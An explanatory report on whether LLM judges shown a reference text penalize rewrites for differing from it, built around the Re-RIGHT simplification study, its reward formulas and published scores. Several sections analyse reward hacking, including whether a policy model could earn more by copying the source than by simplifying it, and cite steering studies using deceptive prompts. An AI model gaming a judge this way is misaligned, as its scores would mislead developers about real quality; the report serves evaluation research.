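# LLM judges given a reference text: do their coherence scores reward similarity?

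## How a language model grades text, and what a reference adds

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to grade text written by a person or another model. The practice took hold after Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, proposed it as a cheap substitute for human raters of chatbots. They found that the verdicts of GPT-4, an OpenAI model, matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people matched one another. Judges now grade summaries, translations and student essays, and developers use their scores to train other models. The prompt often includes a reference text as well as the text to be graded, called the candidate. The reference gives the judge something to compare the candidate with, but the judge may then lower the candidate's score for being unlike the reference, even when the candidate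 is just as good.

Text simplification means rewriting hard prose in easier words. For example, a Wikipedia article describes pigeon photography as an aerial photography technique that the German apothecary Julius Neubronner invented in 1907, and adds that he also used pigeons to deliver medications. A version for near-beginners calls it "a way of taking photos from the air", which "was made in 1907 by a man named Julius Neubronner from Germany", and says he used pigeons "to carry medicine". Both versions appear in Jeong, Park and Yu's *Right at My Level* (2026), which presents Re-RIGHT, a simplifier trained partly on scores from a judge that was given the original text.

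Suppose a judge reads the two versions side by side and gives the easier one 78 out of 100 for how naturally it reads. Some of the 22-point deduction looks deserved, since English speakers do not usually say that someone "made" a technique. But "taking photos from the air" is good English, and a judge that deducts points for it is penalizing the absence of "aerial photography". The score does not show how many points were lost for each reason. Jeong and colleagues report that coherence scores from judges of this kind tend to fall as the two texts become less alike. The rewrites could be getting worse, the judges could be penalizing difference itself, or both.

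### Three ways to ask for a grade

In pointwise scoring the judge sees one candidate and gives it a number. A minimal prompt might run:

> Rate how well the following text reads, from 1 to 10. Reply with the number only.

Applications that need an absolute mark rely on this format. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) lists several, including reward modelling, rubric-based grading and educational feedback. How well the scores agree with human ratings can depend on the numbers used to label the scale. Fujinuma (2025) had judges rate the coherence of news summaries on a five-point scale and changed only the labels of the points (*Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*). One small model's rank correlation with human ratings (1 would be perfect) was 0.26 when the scale ran from 2 to 6 and 0.43 when it ran from 3 to 7.

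Pairwise comparison does away with the scale:

> Here are two texts, A and B. Which one reads better? Reply A, B or tie.

A direct comparison shows which text the judge prefers but not by how much, and the result can depend on which text comes first. When Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 pairs of very similar answers and then swapped their order, its verdict stayed the same in only 65% of cases. Evaluators therefore commonly run each pair in both orders. A judge's comparisons can also conflict with its scores. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) found that this happened on 23% of pairs for Llama-3.1-70B, including cases where one format gave a tie and the other did not.

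Comparative prompting is a hybrid. The judge sees two texts but grades only one of them:

> Here are an original text and a rewritten version. Compared with the original, how well does the rewrite read, from 0 to 100?

The phrase "compared with" is ambiguous in that wording. A judge could interpret it as whether the rewrite reads as well as the original, or as how closely the rewrite follows it. A fluent rewrite that departs from the original deserves a high mark under the first interpretation and a lower mark under the second.

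### Four roles for a reference

How much a judge should reward similarity to the reference depends on the reference's role in the prompt. In text simplification, the reference is the source text to be rewritten. Similarity to the source is some evidence that the rewrite kept the content, but poor evidence that it reads well. Too much similarity is a sign of failure, because an exact copy of the source has not been simplified.

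A model answer is different because someone has approved it as correct or good. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends giving the judge one for factual tasks where its own knowledge may be unreliable. If a physics problem has one numerical result, matching that result is nearly the same as being right, but matching the method or wording is not. The marking prompt in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) reflects this distinction. It tells the judge to compare the student's response with the model solution but to credit an alternative method if it is clearly correct. A prompt in *Training an LLM-as-a-Judge Model* (2025) similarly tells the judge that the reference may not be the only possible answer.

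Some prompts explicitly instruct the judge to reward similarity to the reference. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares two prompts. RefEval presents the reference as an example of a successful response, and the judge decides which of two candidates better follows the instruction. RefMatch instructs the judge to pick the candidate with "closer similarity to the reference", so a judge that penalizes differences from the reference is following its prompt.

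A scored example shows the judge what earned a particular mark. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) treats such examples as separate from reference answers, but the prompt template in Li, Dou and colleagues' *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) combines the two in an optional slot for a reference answer that carries a mark, such as "Score 5". Resembling a text that earned 5 counts in a candidate's favour, and resembling one that earned 2 counts against it, but only if the resemblance lies in whatever earned the mark. Li and colleagues began studying scoring bias after they added one example of a 4-point response to a prompt for grading a financial assistant and saw the scores of unrelated answers shift.

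Finally, the reference may be a rival output, as in pairwise comparison. Two nearly identical texts should get nearly the same grade, but a judge can't tell from their similarity whether both are good or both are bad.

### Reading well, keeping the meaning, looking alike

Coherence is how well the parts of a text hang together. Naturalness is whether the text sounds like a competent native speaker wrote it. Researchers use the words loosely, and Re-RIGHT's "coherence score" comes from a prompt about naturalness and fluency. A careful reader could assess either property from the candidate alone, without seeing any other text.

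Faithfulness and similarity are both relations between two texts. A candidate is faithful to its source if it says what the source says. One test is entailment, which means checking whether each text follows from the other. Similarity, in this report, means shared words and phrasing. A common measure is the Jaccard index, the number of distinct words that two texts share divided by the number of distinct words that appear in either. For the pigeon sentence, leaving out grammatical words and "also", the original has 13 distinct words and the easier version has 16. They share six: "pigeon", "photography", "1907", "use" and the two parts of Neubronner's name. The index is 6 / (13 + 16 − 6), or about 0.26. Yet the easier version loses little of the content besides Neubronner's trade. Conversely, inserting a single "not" can reverse a text's meaning while barely changing its similarity to the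 original.

### Separating worse from different

A simple equation keeps the two explanations of a low score apart:

score = quality + (w × similarity) + noise

Quality is how good the candidate really is on what the score should measure, which for a coherence score is how well it reads. Similarity to the reference runs from 0 to 1, and the weight w is the number of points the judge adds when similarity is 1. Noise is random variation. The equation adapts one in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026), in which a judge's score is true quality plus bias plus noise. The penalty for difference is the number of points a candidate loses through w for being less similar to the reference, with quality held fixed. If w is 20, a candidate whose similarity falls from 0.9 to 0.4 loses 10 points even though its quality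 is unchanged.

Nobody observes quality directly, however. What a researcher can easily compute is how scores change with similarity across a batch of texts, and that slope mixes two things. If the noise has nothing to do with similarity, then

slope of score on similarity = w + b

where b is the slope of quality itself on similarity. A plain correlation between similarity and score therefore cannot establish a penalty for difference. In simplification there is good reason to expect b to be above zero, because the further a model moves from polished source prose, the more chances it has to write something clumsy.

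Here are four invented rewrites of one passage, with the noise set to zero:

| Rewrite | Similarity | Judge's score | Quality if w = 0 | Quality if w = 20 | Quality if w = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 88 | 88 | 70 | 61 |
| B | 0.7 | 82 | 82 | 68 | 61 |
| C | 0.5 | 76 | 76 | 66 | 61 |
| D | 0.3 | 70 | 70 | 64 | 61 |

All three quality columns reproduce the scores exactly. With w at 0, the judge is fair and the rewrites do get worse. With w at 20, quality and similarity still fall together, but quality accounts for only 6 points of the drop from A to D, and the penalty for difference accounts for the other 12. With w at 30, the rewrites are equally good and the whole drop is penalty. The slope is 30 points in every case. Collecting more rewrites from the same system would not help distinguish these cases if quality and similarity kept falling together.

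A text that breaks the pattern would help. Suppose a skilled editor produces a rewrite that reads exactly as well as A but is as unlike the source as D (similarity 0.3). It should score 88 if w is 0, 76 if w is 20 and 70 if w is 30. Another approach is to keep the candidate fixed and change the reference, which alters similarity without changing how well the candidate reads.

Clean comparisons of the first sort are hard to make. When Zheng and colleagues tested whether judges favour their own writing, they could not easily rephrase a response in another model's style without also changing its quality. Wang, Hao and colleagues avoided this problem by adding a known bias to a judge, such as a bonus for certain words, and recording the score with and without the bonus. They then used an odds ratio to measure how strongly the favoured feature was associated with real success. This is the odds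 of finding the feature in successful answers divided by the odds of finding it in failed ones. Early in training on one dataset, the ratio was 0.53 for self-praise and 1.09 for the favoured words, so self-praise was more common in failed answers, while the words were about equally common in both. The same method can't be used directly on an ordinary judge's preference for similarity, if it has one, because researchers can't turn that preference off to get a second score.

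### When scores become rewards

A judge's scores matter more when they are used to train a model. The model being trained is called the policy model, and the reward is the number that training pushes it to increase. Reward hacking is when the reward rises because the policy model has found something the judge scores highly, while real quality stalls or falls.

In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the policy model writes several answers to the same prompt (eight in Re-RIGHT), and each answer receives a reward. The algorithm compares each reward with the group average, then makes above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely. Only differences within the group count, so a judge that scores every answer ten points too low does not affect training. Rewarding similarity can change those differences. Suppose the four rewrites in the table formed one group and w were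 30. Although they are equally good, A would score 9 points above the average of 79 and D 9 points below, so the policy model would learn to stay close to the source.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of answers, one of them labelled "better". Training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. The literature calls this copy the reference model, but it is unrelated to a reference text. A judge can supply the labels, as it did for Shi and colleagues. Basic DPO uses only the label, so a penalty for differing from the reference text does harm when it is large enough to change the winner. If one answer is better by 5 points and its rival is closer to the reference text by 0.4, the penalty's weight w has to exceed 12.5 for the wrong answer to win.

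### Checking a judge against people

Researchers usually test a judge by how well it agrees with humans. For pairwise comparison, accuracy is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the same text as human annotators. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) applies the same measure to scores by checking which of two texts received the higher number. Mean absolute error is the average distance between the judge's mark and the human mark. Rank correlation ignores that distance and measures how closely the judge's ordering of the texts matches the human ordering. Its most common form, Spearman's, is 1 when the two orders are the same, 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one is the exact reverse of the other.

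Marks can be right on average and still rank the texts wrongly. Yeadon and colleagues give the example of five essays that deserve 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20, and a marker who gives the same five marks in reverse. The average is still 16 and the spread is identical, but the rank correlation is −1 and the mean absolute error is 4.8. A second marker who takes 5 points off every essay has a slightly larger error, 5, but a perfect rank correlation. A penalty for differing from the reference can produce either kind of failure. If the candidates are all about equally unlike the reference, their marks will be too low but in the right order, whereas if some are much closer to it than others, the order can also be wrong.

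Both patterns occur in real marking. *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026) reports that a model without the answer key marked physics solutions too high overall, but its marks tracked the human marks closely, with a Pearson correlation of 0.83 (a measure of how nearly two sets of numbers follow a straight line). Yeadon and colleagues found the opposite with 55 scripts of short physics essays. After they put scored examples in the prompt, the models' average mark was 64.0 against a human average of 66.3, and the mean absolute error of the models' combined marks fell from 13.4 to 3.2. But the rank correlation between those combined marks and the human marks was 0.034. The human markers barely agreed among themselves, with an average rank correlation of 0.054, so there was almost no consistent ranking for a model to match.

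## A text simplifier trained against a comparative judge

Re-RIGHT is a small model that rewrites Wikipedia articles in English, Japanese, Korean or Chinese for a chosen level of language learner. Jeong and colleagues posted a preprint of the study in April 2026 and published it that July at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They cite research that learners need to know roughly 95 to 98% of the words in a text to read it fluently. Wikipedia falls far short of that for beginners. In the English articles they collected, only 20.2% of the content words belonged to A1, the lowest of the six levels (A1 to C2) in the Common European Framework of Reference, a standard scale for language learners.

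Simply asking a larger model for easier words did not work well. When GPT-5.2 was told to use nothing above A1, only 45.1% of the content words in its rewrites were at that level. Gemma 3 12B did best of the eleven models tested, at 57.0%. Results in the other languages were worse. At the easiest Korean level, the eleven models averaged 29.8%, about ten percentage points above the unsimplified articles.

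Earlier text simplifiers learned from sentences labelled by level, most of them in English. Re-RIGHT needs only word lists and difficult articles. The word lists give a level for 43,786 dictionary forms across the four languages. The articles are 8,057 of Wikipedia's "Featured Articles", which its editors pick as the site's best, cut into passages of at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). Each passage appears once for every target level. After sampling equally from the four languages, Jeong and colleagues had 69,220 items and kept a tenth of them for testing. Nobody wrote an example simplification of any passage, so the judge could compare a rewrite only with the original.

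The policy model is Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. A single copy handles every language and level. It is instructed to replace words above the target level, leave nothing out, and keep the number and structure of the sentences. A good rewrite should therefore resemble the original in structure even when most of the difficult words have been replaced.

In training, the policy model writes eight candidates for each passage, and Qwen3-14B, a larger model from the same family, judges them. Two other models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-32B, provide the published coherence scores. Using different judges for the test guards against rewarding a policy model that has only learned to produce text Qwen3-14B rates highly. The separation is only partial, because Qwen3-32B is from the same family as the training judge and the paper reports only the average of the two test judges'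 scores.

### Three rewards

Each candidate receives separate rewards for vocabulary coverage, semantic preservation and coherence, and the vocabulary reward counts double. Jeong and colleagues chose these weights by experiment and found that weighting vocabulary heavily kept training stable.

To measure vocabulary coverage, a program reduces each word to its dictionary form, discards names and grammatical words, and calculates the share of remaining words at or below the target level. Any word missing from the lists counts as too difficult. The reward is the candidate's coverage minus the original's. Suppose 12 of 40 content words in the original are easy enough (0.30), and 30 of 40 in the rewrite are (0.75). The reward is then 0.45, or 0.90 after applying the double weight.

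The subtraction makes rewards easier to interpret, since a rewrite that changes nothing gets zero. It has no effect on training, because it lowers the rewards of all eight candidates by the same amount and GRPO compares them only with one another.

The semantic preservation score measures how well the rewrite keeps the original's meaning. The program matches each sentence of the original with one to four consecutive sentences of the rewrite, because a long sentence often has to become several short ones. A small language model then tests each match for entailment. A match earns 1 if entailment holds in both directions, 0.5 if it holds in only one and 0 if it holds in neither, and the reward is the average over all the original's sentences. A rewrite with fewer sentences than the original gets a reward of 0, which discourages the policy model from summarizing.

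Neither of these rewards depends on how well the rewrite reads, so a policy model could score well on both with prose that no native speaker would write. The judge is there to prevent that.

### What the judge is asked

The judge's prompt contains the original, the rewrite and a scale for naturalness:

| Score | Meaning, in brief |
|---|---|
| 100 | Could pass for well-edited writing by a native speaker |
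| 80–99 | Highly natural, with minor slips |
| 60–79 | Understandable, but with several awkward expressions |
| 30–59 | Clearly machine-written, often unnatural or repetitive |
| 0–29 | Incoherent or broken |

None of these bands mentions the original, but the main instruction is to rate only how natural and fluent the simplified text is "as a rewrite of" it. That phrase leaves some room for a judge to consider how closely the rewrite follows its source. The next sentence of the prompt reduces that room, since it tells the judge to rate naturalness as if a native speaker had written the text.

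The instructions below the scale direct the judge to deduct heavily for repeated template phrases, which a policy model might use to fill a passage with easy words, and for awkward connecting phrases and sentence patterns. The judge should not reward simplicity that sounds unnatural, but the prompt adds that "Simple but fully natural text should still receive a high score." A judge that followed this instruction perfectly would deduct nothing for replacing "aerial photography" with "taking photos from the air". If judges do penalize differences from the reference text under this prompt, they are going against its explicit wording.

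The judge must answer with a single whole number from 0 to 100 and no explanation, and the study ran all its models without their step-by-step reasoning modes. This reduces the compute needed for scoring, which matters when every passage has eight candidates, but it leaves no record of why a rewrite got 76 rather than 90.

### Turning the score into a reward

The policy model does not receive the judge's score directly. Jeong and colleagues first put it through this formula:

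coherence reward = max(1 − ((1 − s) / (1 − a))², 0) − b × J

Here s is the judge's score divided by 100, a is 0.6, b is 0.05, and J measures how many of the original's difficult words the rewrite has kept. Leaving J aside for the moment, the formula gives these values:

| Judge's score | Reward before the copying penalty |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 |
| 95 | 0.98 |
| 90 | 0.94 |
| 80 | 0.75 |
| 70 | 0.44 |
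| 60 or below | 0 |

The value of a is the top of the band that the prompt describes as machine-written, so text in that band gets no reward. Above that band, the squared term makes each lost point reduce the reward by more than the one before. Jeong and colleagues tried a linear penalty, which reduces the reward by the same amount for every lost point, and found that it consistently led the policy model to write rather unnatural text.

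The reason may be that the squared formula makes it harder for the policy model to offset lost fluency with easy words. If the coherence reward were simply the score divided by 100, a fall from 80 to 70 would reduce it by 0.10. Because vocabulary counts double, five more percentage points of coverage would make up the loss, and the policy model could keep trading fluency for easy words at that rate. Under the squared formula, the same fall reduces the reward by 0.31, which would take almost 16 points of coverage to offset. Losses near the top of the scale are still easy to offset, since a fall from 95 to 85 reduces the reward by 0.125, equivalent to about six points of coverage.

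The curve would also change how much a penalty for difference lowers the reward. If a judge took five points off a rewrite that deserved 95, the reward would drop by about 0.05, but the same deduction from a rewrite that deserved 80 would lower it by 0.14. The same bias would therefore reduce the reward about three times as much when the rewrite was already somewhat awkward, as rewrites for beginners often are.

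The last part of the formula, b × J, is a penalty for copying. J is the Jaccard index described earlier, but calculated only on words above the target level, so keeping easy words adds no penalty. Suppose the original has ten words above that level, and the rewrite keeps four of them and adds two new ones. The texts share four difficult words out of twelve distinct ones, so J is 0.33 and the penalty is 0.017. The penalty is meant to stop the policy model from getting a high coherence score by returning the original, which is already fluent.

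The penalty is small. An exact copy has a J of 1 and loses 0.05, which the policy model could recover by gaining 2.5 points of vocabulary coverage. Jeong and colleagues report only that this setting gave stable training.

### What the training achieved

Training raised vocabulary coverage and semantic preservation scores but lowered coherence scores in all four languages. Each table cell gives vocabulary coverage, semantic preservation and coherence, in that order, out of 100. The coherence figures are the test judges' raw scores, without the squared term or the copying penalty.

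| Language | Untrained model | Re-RIGHT |
|---|---|---|
| English | 72.6 / 75.3 / 86.9 | 81.6 / 80.8 / 82.9 |
| Japanese | 53.9 / 65.4 / 88.7 | 71.9 / 78.0 / 81.4 |
| Korean | 55.2 / 75.7 / 89.1 | 70.4 / 87.1 / 84.4 |
| Chinese | 55.2 / 62.0 / 90.2 | 80.2 / 76.6 / 83.7 |

The Japanese figures for Re-RIGHT come from the paper's level-by-level results because the Japanese row of its main table mistakenly lists the averages for all four languages (76.0, 80.6 and 83.1). With the correct Japanese figure, the paper's headline average coverage gain over the original articles in the three Asian languages is 27.4 points, not the 28.8 that Jeong and colleagues report.

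Although Re-RIGHT is a very small model, it covered more vocabulary in English than Gemini 2.5 Flash (81.6 against 77.7), with almost the same coherence score (82.9 against 82.8). But its coverage at A1 was 57.7%, well short of what a beginner needs and hardly better than that of Gemma 3 12B without special training. On news articles, which it was not trained on, coverage and coherence held up, but the average meaning score fell from 80.6 to about 70.

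The rewrites are uneven. The pigeon article describes a harness that held "a lightweight time-delayed miniature camera". In Re-RIGHT's A1 version, the pigeon wears "a small metal thing on its chest", and the next sentence begins "On that chest, a small camera". The B1 version wrongly says the camera "worked slowly", while the B2 version correctly says it worked "after a short delay". Another A1 rewrite calls the Challenger disaster "the Space Shuttle Challenger problem". A fair judge would deduct points from some of these sentences even if it gave no weight to similarity to the original.

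To find out what each reward contributed, Jeong and colleagues repeated the training with parts of the system removed. These are averages across languages and levels:

| Version | Vocabulary coverage | Semantic preservation | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 59.2 | 69.5 | 88.7 |
| All three rewards | 76.0 | 80.6 | 83.1 |
| Sentences matched one to one | 74.0 | 73.3 | 83.7 |
| No semantic preservation reward | 84.0 | 52.7 | 83.1 |
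| No coherence reward | 88.6 | 79.4 | 54.6 |

Without the coherence reward, the policy model reached the highest coverage of any version and kept nearly all of its meaning score, but its coherence score fell to 54.6, inside the machine-written band. Including the reward therefore lowered coverage by 12.6 points and raised coherence by 28.5. This is good evidence that the judge strongly influences what the policy model writes, but weaker evidence that the writing improved as much as the scores did, because the scores came from other language models using the same kind of comparison. The authors acknowledge that their evidence for meaning and naturalness comes largely from automated scoring, and they call for long-term studies with people in real educational settings.

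The version without a semantic preservation reward scored almost 28 points lower on meaning than the full system but had the same coherence score, 83.1. This shows that the judges' coherence scores were not a second measure of meaning.

### Would copying the original pay?

If judges reward text for resembling the original, the safest strategy for the policy model might be to change nothing. Whether this works depends on all three rewards together. Jeong and colleagues do not work through this case, so the arithmetic below applies their formula to their published averages.

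If the judge gives an exact copy a score of 100, the copy's vocabulary reward is 0 because coverage has not improved, and its semantic preservation reward is 1 because every sentence entails itself. Its coherence reward is 1 minus the copying penalty of 0.05. The total is 0 + 1 + 0.95 = 1.95, whatever the target level.

For the trained model at English A1, average coverage rose from 20.2% in the originals to 57.7%, a gain of 0.375, which doubles to 0.75. The meaning score of 78.2 adds 0.78. The coherence score of 76.4 becomes 1 − (0.236 / 0.4)², or 0.65. The total is 2.18, before a copying penalty that can't exceed 0.05. The same calculation for all six English levels gives:

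| Target level | Vocabulary (doubled) | Semantic preservation | Coherence | Total | Exact copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 2.18 | 1.95 |
| A2 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 2.24 | 1.95 |
| B1 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 2.15 | 1.95 |
| B2 | 0.33 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 1.99 | 1.95 |
| C1 | 0.24 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 1.96 | 1.95 |
| C2 | 0.19 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 1.94 | 1.95 |

(Totals use unrounded figures, so some differ by 0.01 from the sum of the columns.)

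Copying the original scores clearly lower than the trained model at the three easier levels and about the same at the three harder ones. At C2, the original has 81.9% coverage, so a perfect vocabulary score could add only 0.36 to the total. The trained model gains about half of that but loses about the same amount through small changes of meaning.

The vocabulary reward deters copying more than the copying penalty does. At A1 it gives the trained model 0.75, fifteen times the largest possible copying penalty. Without the penalty, a copy would earn 2.00 and still score below the trained model's rewrite. At C2 the vocabulary reward is 0.19, nearly four times the maximum penalty, but it only just offsets what the rewrite loses elsewhere. The copying penalty has some effect at this level, lowering the copy's total from 2.00 to within about 0.01 of the trained model's.

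Such a small gap can still matter. GRPO, introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), also divides each candidate's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. If the eight totals have a standard deviation of 0.2, a lead of 0.01 is negligible. If the standard deviation is 0.02, the same lead counts as half a standard deviation and noticeably affects the policy model's update.

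These totals are approximate. The coherence scores come from the two test judges, while Qwen3-14B gave the scores used in training and may have been stricter or more lenient. The total for a copy assumes a coherence score of 100. If the judge gave copies 90, their total would be 1.89 and the trained model would be slightly ahead at every level. Using average scores also somewhat overstates the trained model's reward, because the squared term lowers the reward for low scores more than it raises it for high ones. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 8 points, the true average coherence reward would be about 0.04 lower than the table shows. None of these issues would change the order at A1, where the trained model leads by 0.23, but any of them could change it at C2.

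The calculation covers only the extreme case, copying. A policy model can also be cautious without copying, for instance by keeping one difficult phrase because the easier wording would lower its coherence score. At a score of 80, losing one point of coherence lowers the reward as much as gaining 1.25 points of coverage raises it. Replacing a difficult word therefore raises the reward only if the gain in coverage outweighs the judge's deduction, whether or not the deduction is justified.

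### The authors' claim about similarity

Jeong and colleagues discuss the fall in coherence in an appendix on the trade-off between coverage and coherence. They write that, because of how comparative prompting works, scores from LLM judges "tend to decrease as the two texts become more dissimilar". Simplifying a text makes it less like the original, so the judge tends to penalize the changes the system is meant to make. In the main text, they make the point more strongly, writing that low vocabulary coverage "inevitably leads to higher coherence" when the output stays close to the original. On this view, a system does well if it gains a lot of coverage and loses only a little coherence.

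The paper offers this explanation for its results but does not test it separately. It has no experiment in which a judge scores the same rewrites with and without the originals, and it does not measure how scores change with similarity when the quality of the writing stays the same. The same appendix also attributes the lower scores to the size of the policy model, and describes a decrease as inevitable with models of around 4 billion parameters, especially outside English. This is a different explanation, because a small model may write clumsy Korean, which a judge could notice without seeing the original.

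They write that researchers "may be able to mitigate this issue" with larger policy and evaluator models, which covers both possibilities. If the rewrites really are worse than the originals, a larger policy model should help by writing more natural prose. A larger judge might be better at recognizing good prose that differs from the original, which would help if the judge is penalizing difference. If someone enlarged both at once and the scores rose, it would be unclear which problem had gone away.

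Jeong and colleagues point out that their method does not depend on one model or one kind of text. They trained Gemma 3 4B in the same way and got similar results in English, scoring 81.5 for coverage, 79.9 for meaning and 80.8 for coherence. But this model is the same size as the first, so the result is little evidence of how a larger one would perform. The published scores already come from judges about twice the size of the one used in training, and those scores still fell from 88.7 to 83.1.

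## Whether the simplifier's scores show a penalty for difference

Rewriting an encyclopedia article for advanced learners takes fewer changes than rewriting it for beginners. If judges deduct points for unlikeness to the original, coherence scores should therefore be higher at the harder target levels. In Re-RIGHT they are, and in English they rise at every step:

| Target level | Coverage, original | Coverage, rewrite | Gain | Coherence |
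|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 20.2 | 57.7 | 37.5 | 76.4 |
| A2 | 37.5 | 76.0 | 38.5 | 77.7 |
| B1 | 58.0 | 84.6 | 26.6 | 82.1 |
| B2 | 73.5 | 89.8 | 16.3 | 84.4 |
| C1 | 77.2 | 89.3 | 12.1 | 87.8 |
| C2 | 81.9 | 91.2 | 9.3 | 88.6 |

The gain in coverage roughly indicates how much vocabulary the model replaced. Coherence is about 0.4 points lower for each extra point of gain, and the six levels lie very close to a straight line (correlation −0.99). The other languages follow the same pattern over a narrower range, such as 80.5 to 86.4 in Chinese. Jeong and colleagues also found it on English news articles (76.4 to 88.8) and with Gemma 3 4B as the policy model (76.2 to 84.6).

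In all four languages, the largest gain comes at the second-easiest level but the lowest coherence score comes at the easiest, which fits a penalty for difference less well. The differences in coherence are only about a point, and gain doesn't reflect every change, since replacing a C1 word with a B1 word doesn't raise A1 coverage. Still, clumsy writing would also produce the lowest scores at the easiest level, where the permitted vocabulary is smallest.

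### Systems with similar coverage

The link between coverage and coherence is weaker when different systems are compared at the same target levels. The figures are averages for the two easiest English levels, A1 and A2. FUDGE favours permitted words as the model writes, and is applied here to the untrained 4B model.

| System | Vocabulary coverage | Semantic preservation | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
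| Untrained 4B model | 50.4 | 72.3 | 83.7 |
| Untrained 4B model with FUDGE | 53.4 | 71.8 | 83.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.4 | 70.4 | 75.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.1 | 69.2 | 78.7 |
| Re-RIGHT | 66.9 | 78.1 | 77.0 |

GPT-5.2 and the FUDGE version differ by one point in coverage but by 7.3 points in coherence. Training lowered the 4B model's coherence by 6.7 points at these levels, so something other than coverage can change the score by as much as training did. At the easiest Chinese levels, GPT-5.2 had lower coverage than the untrained model (31.0 against 33.3) and lower coherence (86.0 against 89.7). Re-RIGHT's coverage there was 17.5 points higher than Gemini's, but their coherence scores were almost the same (81.0 against 81.2).

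These comparisons rule out a simple trade-off between coverage and coherence, but the judge could still be penalizing difference. Coverage measures whether a rewrite's words are easy, which is a poor guide to whether they come from the original. Replacing "apothecary" with "pharmacist", for example, makes a text less similar to its source without making it suitable for a beginner. GPT-5.2 may have reworded heavily while using difficult vocabulary, in which case its low coherence score could be partly a penalty for difference.

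The version of Re-RIGHT trained without the semantic preservation reward is better evidence against a large penalty. Its rewrites lost much of the meaning, but their coherence score did not fall. They also had higher coverage, so they probably share fewer words with their originals than the full system's rewrites do. If judges penalized that difference heavily, the prose must have improved enough to offset the penalty. That is possible, because this version could drop difficult content without losing reward, and leaving out a hard phrase is easier than simplifying it naturally. However, the Japanese results are also evidence against a large penalty, because meaning scores were 18 points lower on news articles than on Wikipedia, while coherence was only 0.7 lower.

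### Clumsy writing and related models

The simplest rival explanation is that a small vocabulary makes prose awkward. In the A1 version of the pigeon article, the sentence about the camera ends "worked after a short time could be put", while in the C2 version it ends "allowing a small, light camera with a delay feature to be attached". The A1 story of the patent begins "Neubronner wrote a plan in Germany, but first it was not accepted". A reader who had never seen the original would still think the C2 version was better written.

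The judge's prompt also names the language but not the target level, so the judge isn't told when a text is meant for beginners. It may give sophisticated prose higher scores, despite the instruction that simple text can score highly. That bias against simplicity would lower the A1 scores even if the original were removed from the prompt, so it would not be a penalty for difference.

The judges may also favor text from models in their own family. One of the two test judges, Qwen3-32B, is from the same family as the 4B policy model, while no judge is from GPT-5.2's family. This could explain part of the gap between GPT-5.2 and the untrained model. It poorly explains the rise in scores from A1 to C2, because the same model wrote the rewrites at every level and the same judges scored them.

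Measuring family preference requires an independent measure of quality. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out that a judge may score its own answers higher because they are better. Its method subtracts trusted "gold" ratings of the same answers from the judge's scores, but Re-RIGHT has no such ratings. Among the judges *Beyond the Surface* tested, which ranged from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, larger models tended to favour their own writing less. This gives some support to Jeong and colleagues' suggestion that a larger evaluator might help.

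### Coherence scores without a reference

Coherence scores can fall steeply even when the judge has no reference text, as clearly happens in activation steering. Researchers add a vector to a model's internal activations while it writes, to make its answers more honest or more compassionate, for example. Too large a vector garbles the text, so developers often use a coherence score to limit its strength. In *Beyond Linear Steering*, Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025) search for the largest strength at which GPT-4o-Mini still rates the output as coherent.

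In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) gave models system prompts that told them to be deceptive or cold, then used steering to undo the effect. A judge scored coherence separately from honesty and compassion. The honesty judge received a statement of the true facts, but the coherence judge assessed only fluency, structure, grammar and relevance, and the paper describes no reference text for it. On Llama-3.3-70B, answers under the honest prompt averaged 95 for coherence, while answers steered towards honesty averaged 87 to 89 at the strengths the researchers chose. With the simplest method, which adds the same vector at every token, coherence collapsed when they steered for compassion at high strengths in the later layers.

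Other measurements suggest that the text really had deteriorated. In long conversations with a simulated user in distress, the share of repeated four-word sequences within a reply rose from about 4% to 18% under the simplest method. Herbster and colleagues also used the unsteered model, given the honest or compassionate prompt, to calculate the cross-entropy (average surprise per token) of the first 50 tokens of each answer. In most of the Llama tests, cross-entropy was lowest near the chosen strength. It rose at higher strengths when they steered for honesty with the simplest method.

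As a check, the same judge model also picked the better answer from pairs, and the resulting rankings closely matched the order of the scores. But it weighed honesty or compassion together with coherence, so these comparisons don't separately confirm the coherence scores.

The same experiment includes answers that changed a lot without becoming garbled. The deceptive prompt cut Llama's honesty score from 93 to 24, but its coherence score fell only from 95 to 94. The cold prompt lowered coherence more, from 94 to 88. A judge without a reference can evidently give nearly full marks to an answer with very different content if it is still well written.

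Bas and Novak (2025) found a much larger drop in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, where they steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, from talking like a pirate to deceiving people. GPT-4.1 scored each answer for coherence in a separate call, with only the task context, the answer and a short rubric in the prompt. Coherence averaged 49.3 under steering and about 88 when they prompted the model to adopt the behaviour instead. It fell steadily as they increased the steering strength, approaching zero at the top of the range. Expression of the desired trait rose at first and then fell too, which suggests that strong steering was degrading the text, not just making it more unusual.

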